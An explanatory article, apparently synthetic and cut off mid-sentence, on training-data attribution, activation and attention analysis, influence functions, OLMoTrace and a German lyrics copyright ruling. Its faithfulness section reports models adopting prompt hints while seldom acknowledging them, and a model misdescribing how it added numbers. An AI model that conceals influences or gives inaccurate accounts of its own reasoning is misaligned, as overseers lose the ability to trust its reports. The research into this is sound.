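# What training-data attribution, activation analysis and attention analysis can establish about a language model's answer

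## What it means to trace an answer, and what counts as evidence

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Tracing one of its answers means finding out which training documents, which parts of the prompt and which of the intermediate numbers the model computed along the way led to that answer. Researchers use training-data attribution to score training documents by how much each contributed to an output, attention analysis to see which earlier words the model drew information from, and activation analysis to examine the intermediate numbers.

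A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". People ask four questions about this answer. Which training text did the model learn it from? Which words in the prompt mattered? Which intermediate concepts did the model represent, such as Texas, which the prompt never names? How did the model compute the answer? Published research often answers one of these questions but words the finding as if it settled another.

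### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared running vector, the residual stream. There is one such vector at each token position. It passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and every layer adds something to it:

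vector after layer = vector before layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one position. For example, the residual stream at "Dallas" after layer 10 is one activation, and after layer 11 it is another.

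Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, then converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. At the final word of the Dallas prompt, "is", a head might give a weight of 0.7 to "Dallas", 0.2 to "capital" and 0.1 to everything else. It then combines information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at "is".

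After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the raw score for that token as the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit for token y as h·W_y, where h is the final vector and W_y is the stored vector for y. If "Austin" scores 15, "Houston" 12 and "Sacramento" 9, and all other tokens score low enough to ignore, the logit difference between the first two is 3. This makes "Austin" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Houston". The three probabilities are roughly 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%.

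The final vector is a sum, so the logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. An analyst can therefore work out how many of the 15 points a particular head added directly. This is a large part of why transformers are tractable to study. However, the sum does not show the indirect effects a head can have by changing what later layers compute.

The model's computation depends on stored numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training and are different from attention weights. The training program runs the model on real text and measures a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions. If the next token was "Austin" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is 3.0; at 0.95 it is about 0.05. The program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction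 and rate at which the loss would change as each parameter changes, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. The finished parameters contain no record of how each document changed them, so finding out which text the model learned about Austin from requires reconstructing that information afterwards.

### Four grades of claim

Suppose a pupil hands in a correct exam answer and the teacher suspects it came from a textbook. The teacher might claim that the answer reads like a paragraph in the book (resemblance), that the book was in the pupil's bag (presence), that the pupil would have written something else without it (dependence), or that the pupil found the formula on page 40, put in two numbers and copied out the result (mechanism). The teacher could be right about one of these claims and wrong about another.

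Measuring resemblance only requires comparing two texts, by their shared words or by the closeness of their vectors. A web page stating that Austin is the capital of Texas closely resembles the model's answer, even if the page went online a year after training ended and so could not have been in the training data.

For a document, presence means that someone has found it in the training data. For an activation, the usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. If a probe can recover "Texas" from the activation at "Dallas", on prompts outside its own training set, then the information is present there, but this does not show that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different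 directions in the activations, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy which of those directions, if any, the model's later computation relies on. The Dallas prompt could easily mislead them, because Dallas and Texas occur together so often that a probe could well recover "Texas" even from a model that had simply memorised the whole sentence.

Showing that an answer depends on something requires changing that thing and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function with the header randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses,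 so it depended on the parameter names.

The same work shows that finding a concept in a model's activations can reveal little about whether a behaviour depends on it. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. Their outputs almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But for one tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, the outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The result covers only read-only tools, because the researchers excluded methods that alter activations, which come close to running the experiment instead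 of predicting its outcome. Read-only tools of the same kinds had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted quirks.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. They can ablate a component (remove or neutralise it) or patch an activation (copy it in from a different run). On the training side, they can retrain without a document or estimate the effect of doing so with an influence score, which takes far less computation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish an average effect over many prompts from the effect on one particular prompt. Someone studying a single answer needs the second, which means making the change on that prompt and stating what stayed fixed.

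Showing that an answer depends on part of the prompt doesn't show how the model computed it. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes a competent model's answer to "Sacramento", so the answer depends on the city. The model might get the state from the city and then the capital from the state, or it might have memorised a table that pairs cities directly with capitals. Both kinds of model would give the same answers for any city they both know, so swapping those cities can't distinguish them.

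Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same prompt with "Fact:" in front. They broke the model's activity into features, directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and drew a graph of how the features affected one another. In the graph, "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to strengthen "Austin". The graph describes an approximate stand-in for the model, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. The team then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model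 answered "Sacramento" even though its prompt still contained "Dallas".

That is much better evidence for an intermediate step than any edit to the prompt could give. The two-step account is still incomplete, because the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

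A claim about a mechanism also rests on assumptions that the experiment does not test. Intervening on one set of components may change the answer even though another set could have done the same job, so it takes further work to show that the first set is "the mechanism" rather than "a mechanism". Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification". A measured effect shows what changed, but the researcher must still argue why the change singles out this mechanism, for example by ruling out that the intervention activated a dormant parallel pathway. They checked ten papers on model internals and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. A larger check of thirty papers also found none, but it adds little because its coders read only titles and abstracts, where such a section would not appear.

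Joshi and colleagues had 186 claims from 50 papers graded, mostly by language models, and found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. The figure dropped to 47% when they excused conventional phrasing such as "the circuit". They stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were sound, but the pattern still matters when judging someone else's trace. Researchers often write that a model "encodes" or "represents" something on the evidence of a probe, and often write "the circuit" when their interventions haven't ruled out a second one.

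### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction the field still uses. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worried that a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the accompanying explanation persuasive, and take it for the model's actual reasoning.

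They argue that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could recognise the model's true process would not need the explanation. Usefulness cannot test it either, as their example of an unfaithful but useful system shows. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions about when to trust the model, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

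They also reject a pass-or-fail standard for faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a given task or even a single input. The single-input measure is the relevant one for explaining a single answer.

A model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Their graph instead showed one pathway estimating that the sum was near 92 and another using the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. The model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, which is not how it learned to add.

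*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives the general reason to doubt explanations that a model writes after its answer. The model produces such an explanation through a further computation that takes the answer as part of its input, and nothing guarantees that this computation involves whatever caused the answer. Reading more transcripts does not help, because an unmentioned cause may or may not have played a part in producing the explanation.

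A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, deserves more credit because the model computes the answer from text that includes it. But it can omit things that influenced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*: changing a step can change the answer, the answer actually depends on the steps, the steps disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. They review an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

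Those models date from early 2025, and the percentages shift with the method of measurement, so no single rate deserves much weight. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword count on open reasoning models and found hints acknowledged in 87.5% of the thinking text and 28.6% of the final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic graders scored the same outputs as 69.7% and 82.6% faithful.

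Some results on self-explanation are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would flip, and the experimenters checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. It is sensible to treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis about what its answer depends on, and to test it by changing what the explanation names. One rerun is not enough, because the same model and prompt can yield different answers and explanations on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

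### Who can run which method

All of this presupposes access that most people do not have.

| What the analyst holds | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Editing the prompt and rerunning it; asking the model; searching the public web for similar text |
| The parameters as well | Reading attention weights and activations; probes; ablation and patching; graphs of features |
| The parameters and the training data | Searching the real training text; influence scores |
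| Those plus the training code and a large computing budget | Retraining without chosen documents |

The access in the first row is more useful than it looks. It was enough for the test on the renamed parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of that kind at one to two dollars. However, this access establishes only that the answer depends on the prompt. If the service also returns token probabilities, the analyst can detect shifts too small to change the answer itself.

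Anthropic's staff could replace Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California because they have access to the model's parameters. The company has not published them, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on that model. Independent researchers mostly study models whose developers release the parameters, but the training data for those models usually stays private. For example, anyone with the hardware can patch Gemma's activations, but only Google can search its training data for text about where Dallas is.

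## Searching the training data for text that matches the answer

The way to connect an answer to training data that takes the least computation is to search the data for similar text. The search requires the answer and the training text, but not the model's parameters. It can look for exact matches, shared keywords or similar meaning. These are all forms of similarity retrieval, which measures how closely a training text resembles the answer but cannot show whether the answer depended on that text.

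### Exact matching

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace takes an answer from one of these models and highlights the passages that occur word for word in that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool searches all of it, including the examples Ai2 used to turn the raw model into a chat assistant.

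Reading that much text for every query would take far too long, so the tool uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". Writing out the text from each word to the end and sorting alphabetically gives:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

To find the longest match for "the cat slept", the program finds where that phrase would go in the list, between the last two lines. The longest match must be at the start of one of those two lines. The first shares two words with the phrase and the second shares one, so the longest match is "the cat". Each step of the lookup halves the part of the list still to search, so trillions of entries take only about 40 steps. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, gives the size of the index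 as seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for this corpus.

OLMoTrace repeats the lookup from every token of the answer and drops any span that lies inside a longer one. A span cannot run past a full stop or a line break. The tool then ranks the spans by multiplying the corpus frequencies of their tokens. A span of four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus scores 10⁻⁸, while a span of two tokens that each make up 0.001% scores 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter span counts as rarer. The tool keeps the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

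The tool keeps a fixed share of spans, however poor they are, so an answer of that length can have about 20 highlights even if none is meaningful. Liu (2025) also warns in the launch announcement, *Going beyond open data*, that because the tool merges spans, a highlighted passage may not occur in full in any single document. Anyone claiming that a document contains the passage should check the document first.

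OLMoTrace launched with three Ai2 models, and Ai2 extended it to the Olmo 3 family in November 2025 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It cannot trace answers from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their developers keep the training data private. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt the procedure as an open-source program for other fully open models. Indexing OLMo 3's pretraining data alone took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. When they tested the program on 360 passages taken from training documents, it found the text every time and the source document for 357 of them. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents. The search itself is therefore very reliable, and most of the mistakes people make with it are in interpreting the results.

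### Ranking by keywords and by vectors

BM25 is a standard search-engine formula for scoring how well a document fits a query:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the document uses the word, and k and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents. If "Austin" occurs in 2 of 100 documents and "capital" in 50, a common IDF formula gives them weights of 3.7 and 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, using a word five times instead of once multiplies its contribution by only 1.9.

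OLMoTrace uses BM25 only to rank the documents that exact matching has already found. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top-ranked documents, and it rated 63% of them relevant, meaning roughly on the right topic. BM25 can also search a whole corpus by itself to find documents that use the same words in a different order, which exact matching misses, but it does not recognise synonyms.

Vector search can find paraphrases of the answer. A neural network, which may be the model under study or a separate one, turns each text into a vector, and the program ranks documents by the cosine of the angle between their vector and the answer's. In two dimensions, an answer at (0.8, 0.6) and a paraphrase at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while an unrelated text at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their scores are much closer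 together. Barmina and colleagues compared everyday sentences with sentences chosen to be close to the training data, and the second group scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher on average. A reported similarity of 0.83 therefore means little without the score of an ordinary document for comparison.

None of these scores uses information about what happened during training. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts similarity methods in a residual category of attribution methods called "others".

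### What a match is worth

Suppose an answer contains the ten-word phrase "at the end of the day it is important to", which occurs in thousands of training documents. Coincidence alone could produce that many matches. Assume that someone who knows English could guess each word of the phrase from the words before it one time in eight, on average. The chance of finding the phrase at any given position is then (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion, so a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens (counting a word as one token) would contain it about 4,300 times just because people write English. The match is therefore not evidence of where the model got the phrase.

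For forty words that are equally easy to guess, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. If the words are rarer and a reader would guess each one correctly one time in fifty, it falls to about 10⁻⁵⁵. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for either match, and the model very probably memorised the passage from that document or another copy of it.

A match's length alone doesn't show that the model remembered a particular document. Counting from 1 to 40 also takes forty tokens, but a model that gives each next number a probability of 99% will complete the list about two times in three without such a memory. The corpus can help measure how predictable a text is. An infini-gram model, as Barez and colleagues define it, finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and counts how often the next word follows it. If "at the end of the" occurs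 1,000 times and "day" comes next in 300 of them, the model gives "day" a probability of 0.3.

Ordinary text often overlaps with a large training corpus. Barmina and colleagues looked up 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found that 826 appeared in full in OLMo 3's training data. When they prompted models with ordinary sentences that were not in the data, the longest match in each output still averaged 13 to 18 tokens, so a match of that length is normal. Outputs of at least 50 tokens that occurred in full in a training document were much rarer, at no more than 3 in 10,000.

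The programmer Simon Willison gives an example of the weak kind of match in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025). He asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself, and it wrongly wrote that he worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about somebody else. None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with him.

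Even a long, rare match doesn't show that the matching document produced the answer. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, some survived there as shorter fragments, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When the team also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

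So the model did not need the exact copies that a search would have found to complete roughly two in five of the sequences. Deleting the copies did stop it from completing the rest, but this only shows the effect of all the copies together, and memorised text often has a great many. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes the same test on a small OLMo model, which completed many sequences, especially from software licences and other boilerplate.

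In the OLMoTrace paper, Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output or as support for it. Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3, promising that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

A match can still be a useful lead. One OLMo 2 model gave users a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from the later chat training, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its next model, as Liu describes. It is convincing that the model learned the date from those examples, because the date is specific and the pretraining cutoff contradicts it. Retraining the same model without the examples would have tested this explanation.

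Liu's other example is weaker. The model gave the correct answer, 210, for the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the whole expression appears in its training data. Liu suggests that the model could easily have memorised it, but it could also have done the arithmetic. A sensible next step would be to test the model on similar calculations that the data does not contain.

The location of the matches within an answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a decision takes far fewer words than the reasoning for it. Still, an answer reported as matching the training data may match only in its reasoning or explanation, and not in its decision.

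### When the search finds nothing

A model can learn something from training and express it in words that no document contains. For example, it might learn from one page that Dallas is in Texas and from another that Austin is the capital of Texas. A search for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" could miss both pages, even if the model's answer came from them. A search could also miss a source that the model translated or paraphrased.

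Small edits can prevent exact matching from identifying the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

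Counting only exact copies also understates memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that a model was often far more likely to produce a passage with small changes than to produce it exactly. The experiments used 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from OLMo 2's training data and, as a control, 5,000 from after its training cutoff. Such a control is useful for any claim that a model memorised a text, because it shows how often the test gives a positive result on text the model cannot have seen.

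Training data can also be deliberately designed to evade such a search. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that taught a model to complete a chosen text, even though the data shared no sequence of words with that text above a set length. A search that finds no match rules out little more than exact copies in the corpus searched.

### Song lyrics before the Munich court

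GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim when given simple queries.

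The court accepted this. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and held that this memorisation was itself copying under copyright law and that the output was a further infringement. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, drawing on the court's press release, adds that the court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. German law allows some copying for text and data mining. Meese's (2025) *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model.

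The reproduced lyrics are strong evidence of memorisation because song lyrics are long and hard to guess, these lyrics were in the training data, and a simple prompt does not contain the text that the model returns. The lyrics could not have shown which website's copy the models had learned from, but the court did not have to decide that.

The claim that a model contains any text it can reproduce is more open to dispute. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, most of them at Google, use "memorised" to mean that suitable prompts can make a model generate a near-copy. They expressly do not mean that the model contains its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any given item. The lyrics case concerned particular texts that a model did reproduce, so the judgment is compatible with their position, but it does not support the idea that a model stores all the text it was trained on.

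The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 and awarded damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes similar reasoning, in which the model has copied a song because people can get the original out of it, much as a JPEG or MP3 file copies a work while losing some detail. This reasoning contradicts a British court's ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The OpenAI judgment was not final as of September 2026, when Hogan Lovells listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

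## Estimating which training examples changed the answer

The leave-one-out effect of a training document is the change in an answer after retraining the model without that document. Nobody can measure it for every document a language model learned from. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced answers from a model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million training examples. Measuring the effect of every example would take 365 million more training runs.

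Influence functions use the existing model to estimate the effect of deleting a training example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from robust statistics to modern machine learning. They estimate how much the answer's probability would shift, which is usually too little to change the answer. If the model answers "Austin" with 95% probability and deleting a web page lowers that answer's log-probability by 0.01, the probability falls to about 94% and the model still answers "Austin".

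### Deriving the influence score

Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over n examples. At the lowest point the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one training example, z, a little extra weight ε. The lowest point moves slightly, to wherever the new total gradient is zero:

gradient of the average loss + ε × gradient of z's loss = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

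H × dθ/dε + g_z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, and the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z. To see what this does to the answer, q, multiply the movement by the gradient of the answer's loss, g_q:

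change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The factor 1/n is the same for every training example, so most researchers drop it and call g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z the influence score.

The right-hand factor, g_z, measures how strongly the training example pushes the parameters in each direction. It is close to zero if the model already predicts the example almost perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because a larger one would raise the loss on other examples. In a flat direction, the same push produces a large change. The left-hand factor, g_q, measures how much a change in each direction affects this particular answer. A training example therefore scores highly only if it pushes the parameters in a direction where they can move easily and to which the answer is sensitive.

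With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the answer's loss, so the example supported the answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, so removing a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to an example, which flips the sign. Readers of a published list of "most influential" examples need to know which convention it follows, because assuming the wrong one makes supporting documents look like opposing ones.

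### An example with three data points

Take a model with a single parameter, y = θx, and the loss ½(θx − y)². The training data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The best fit is

θ = (1×1 + 2×2 + 1×4) / (1² + 2² + 1²) = 9/6 = 1.5

The second derivative of each example's loss is x², so the average Hessian is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. We can use this to estimate how much the unusual third point mattered.

Its gradient is (θx − y)x = (1.5 − 4) × 1 = −2.5, so the predicted shift in θ from removing it is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−2.5) = −0.42. Refitting on the other two points gives θ = 1, a true shift of −0.50. The model's output at x = 2 is 2θ, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.83, while the actual fall is 1.0, from 3 to 2.

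The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the point being removed. The three points contribute 6 units of curvature, and only 5 remain without the third. Dividing −2.5 by 6 gives the estimate of −0.42, while dividing it by 5 gives the true shift of −0.50. The error is much larger for the second point, which contributes 4 of the 6 units. The estimated shift in θ from removing it is 0.33, and the true shift is 1.0. A single example among millions rarely contributes so much of the curvature. But a large group of near-identical documents can, so adding up their separate scores may badly understate the effect of removing them all.

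Influence scores can also be calculated for a loss instead of an output. Suppose the correct answer at x = 2 is 4. The gradient of that answer's loss is (3 − 4) × 2 = −2, so the third point's influence score is (−2) × ½ × (−2.5) = 2.5. The score is positive because the third point raised the output towards 4.

The derivation assumed that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. Neither holds for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the inverse Hessian is undefined or misleading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual fix, which replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and adds a small constant λ, called damping,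 to the curvature in every direction. The new formula estimates how the finished model would change if someone trained it further with slightly more weight on the example and a penalty for drifting from its current parameters and predictions. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining from scratch.

### Simplifying the curvature

The Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model has 64 quintillion entries, so no computer can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoided forming it. They used an iterative procedure to compute H⁻¹g_q once for each answer, then multiplied the result by the gradient of each training example. However, the procedure can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

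Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and compares g_q with g_z directly. TracIn, a related method, makes the same comparison to estimate how much each training step on example z changed the answer's loss. If a step has learning rate 0.1 and the two gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 1), their dot product is 5 and the step lowers the loss by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. TracIn adds up these changes over the steps that used z, or in practice over a few saved checkpoints. Most large-scale work uses only the final checkpoint.

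Leaving out the curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.5 for A and 4 for B. Damping with λ at a tenth of the average curvature, a common choice, lowers B's score to about 2.2, but B still ranks first.

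K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps a compressed version of the curvature. It treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients arriving at its outputs, so it can store two smaller matrices per layer, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 285 million in total. EK-FAC goes over the data a second time to correct the strength of the curvature along each direction that K-FAC found. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, and used K-FAC alone for their main experiments.

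Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. This was possible partly because they computed influence only through the MLP layers, treating attention as fixed, and searched only a fraction of the training data.

### The cost of the training gradients

Even if estimating the curvature takes little compute, the analyst needs a gradient for every training example. Developers usually train a language model on its data only once or a few times, so calculating the gradients can take about as much compute as training did. Grosse and colleagues put the cost at millions of dollars, and with a simple implementation the analyst would pay it again for each new answer.

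The researchers tried two ways to reduce the computation needed to score the training data. The first used keyword matching to pick 10,000 candidate sequences and scored only those. This is fast, but it can miss relevant sequences that use different words. The second scored many answers in a single pass over the data, storing each answer's gradient in compressed form. This shares the computation among dozens of answers, so it helps little when there is only one to explain.

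Random projection shrinks the training gradients so that the analyst can compute them once and store them. The analyst can reduce a gradient to one number by giving each entry a random sign and adding up the results. For the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), the signs (+, +) give 4 and 3, whose product is 12, and the signs (+, −) give 2 and −1, whose product is −2. Reversing both signs changes neither product, so the average over all four sign patterns is 5, the true dot product. One random number per gradient is far too noisy, but several thousand preserve the dot products fairly well. TRAK is the best-known method of this kind, and it also estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

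Stored gradients still take up a lot of disk space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGRA, a more efficient relative of TRAK, on the small model GPT-2 and 233,000 training sequences. It needed 575 gibibytes of storage and took 211 seconds to answer a batch of queries, with about 96% of that time spent loading gradients from disk. EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, took 20 hours. Their method, LoRIF, approximates each layer's compressed gradient as the product of a column and a row of numbers, so a 64-by-64 table takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. They used it to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The smallest version of LoRIF needed 334 gibibytes and took under four minutes for 1,000 queries. That time excludes the initial pass to compute the gradients.

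TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, is the one that has covered a whole pretraining corpus. For each of the 365 million examples, the program:

1. computes the gradient of the loss, summed over the example's tokens;
2. divides each entry by its typical size, which the training optimiser had already estimated;
3. projects the result to 65,536 numbers;
4. corrects for curvature, using a matrix estimated from the projected gradients;
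5. scales the result to length 1.

It treats the answer in the same way and takes the dot product. The stored index comes to about 24 trillion numbers.

The last two steps change what the score means. Scaling gradients to length 1 stops documents with unusually large gradients from topping every list, but it also turns the score into a cosine between −1 and 1. The score can still rank documents, but it no longer estimates how much the answer's loss would change. The curvature matrix also mixes in gradients from a set of similar test questions, to give less weight to whatever they have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". A document's score for one answer can therefore depend on which other questions the researchers included.

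Attribution has since become faster. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model using four H200 graphics processors. They measured speed on 512 training sequences and did not search for the sources of an answer. EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences a second. At that rate, a corpus of 365 million sequences would take roughly two years on the same hardware, although the work is easy to divide among more machines.

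### Following the training run

All of the methods so far, apart from the full form of TracIn, look only at the finished model. Trajectory methods follow the run that produced it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, define their target as the effect of deleting an example from one training step while every other step uses the same data in the same order. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the estimate is

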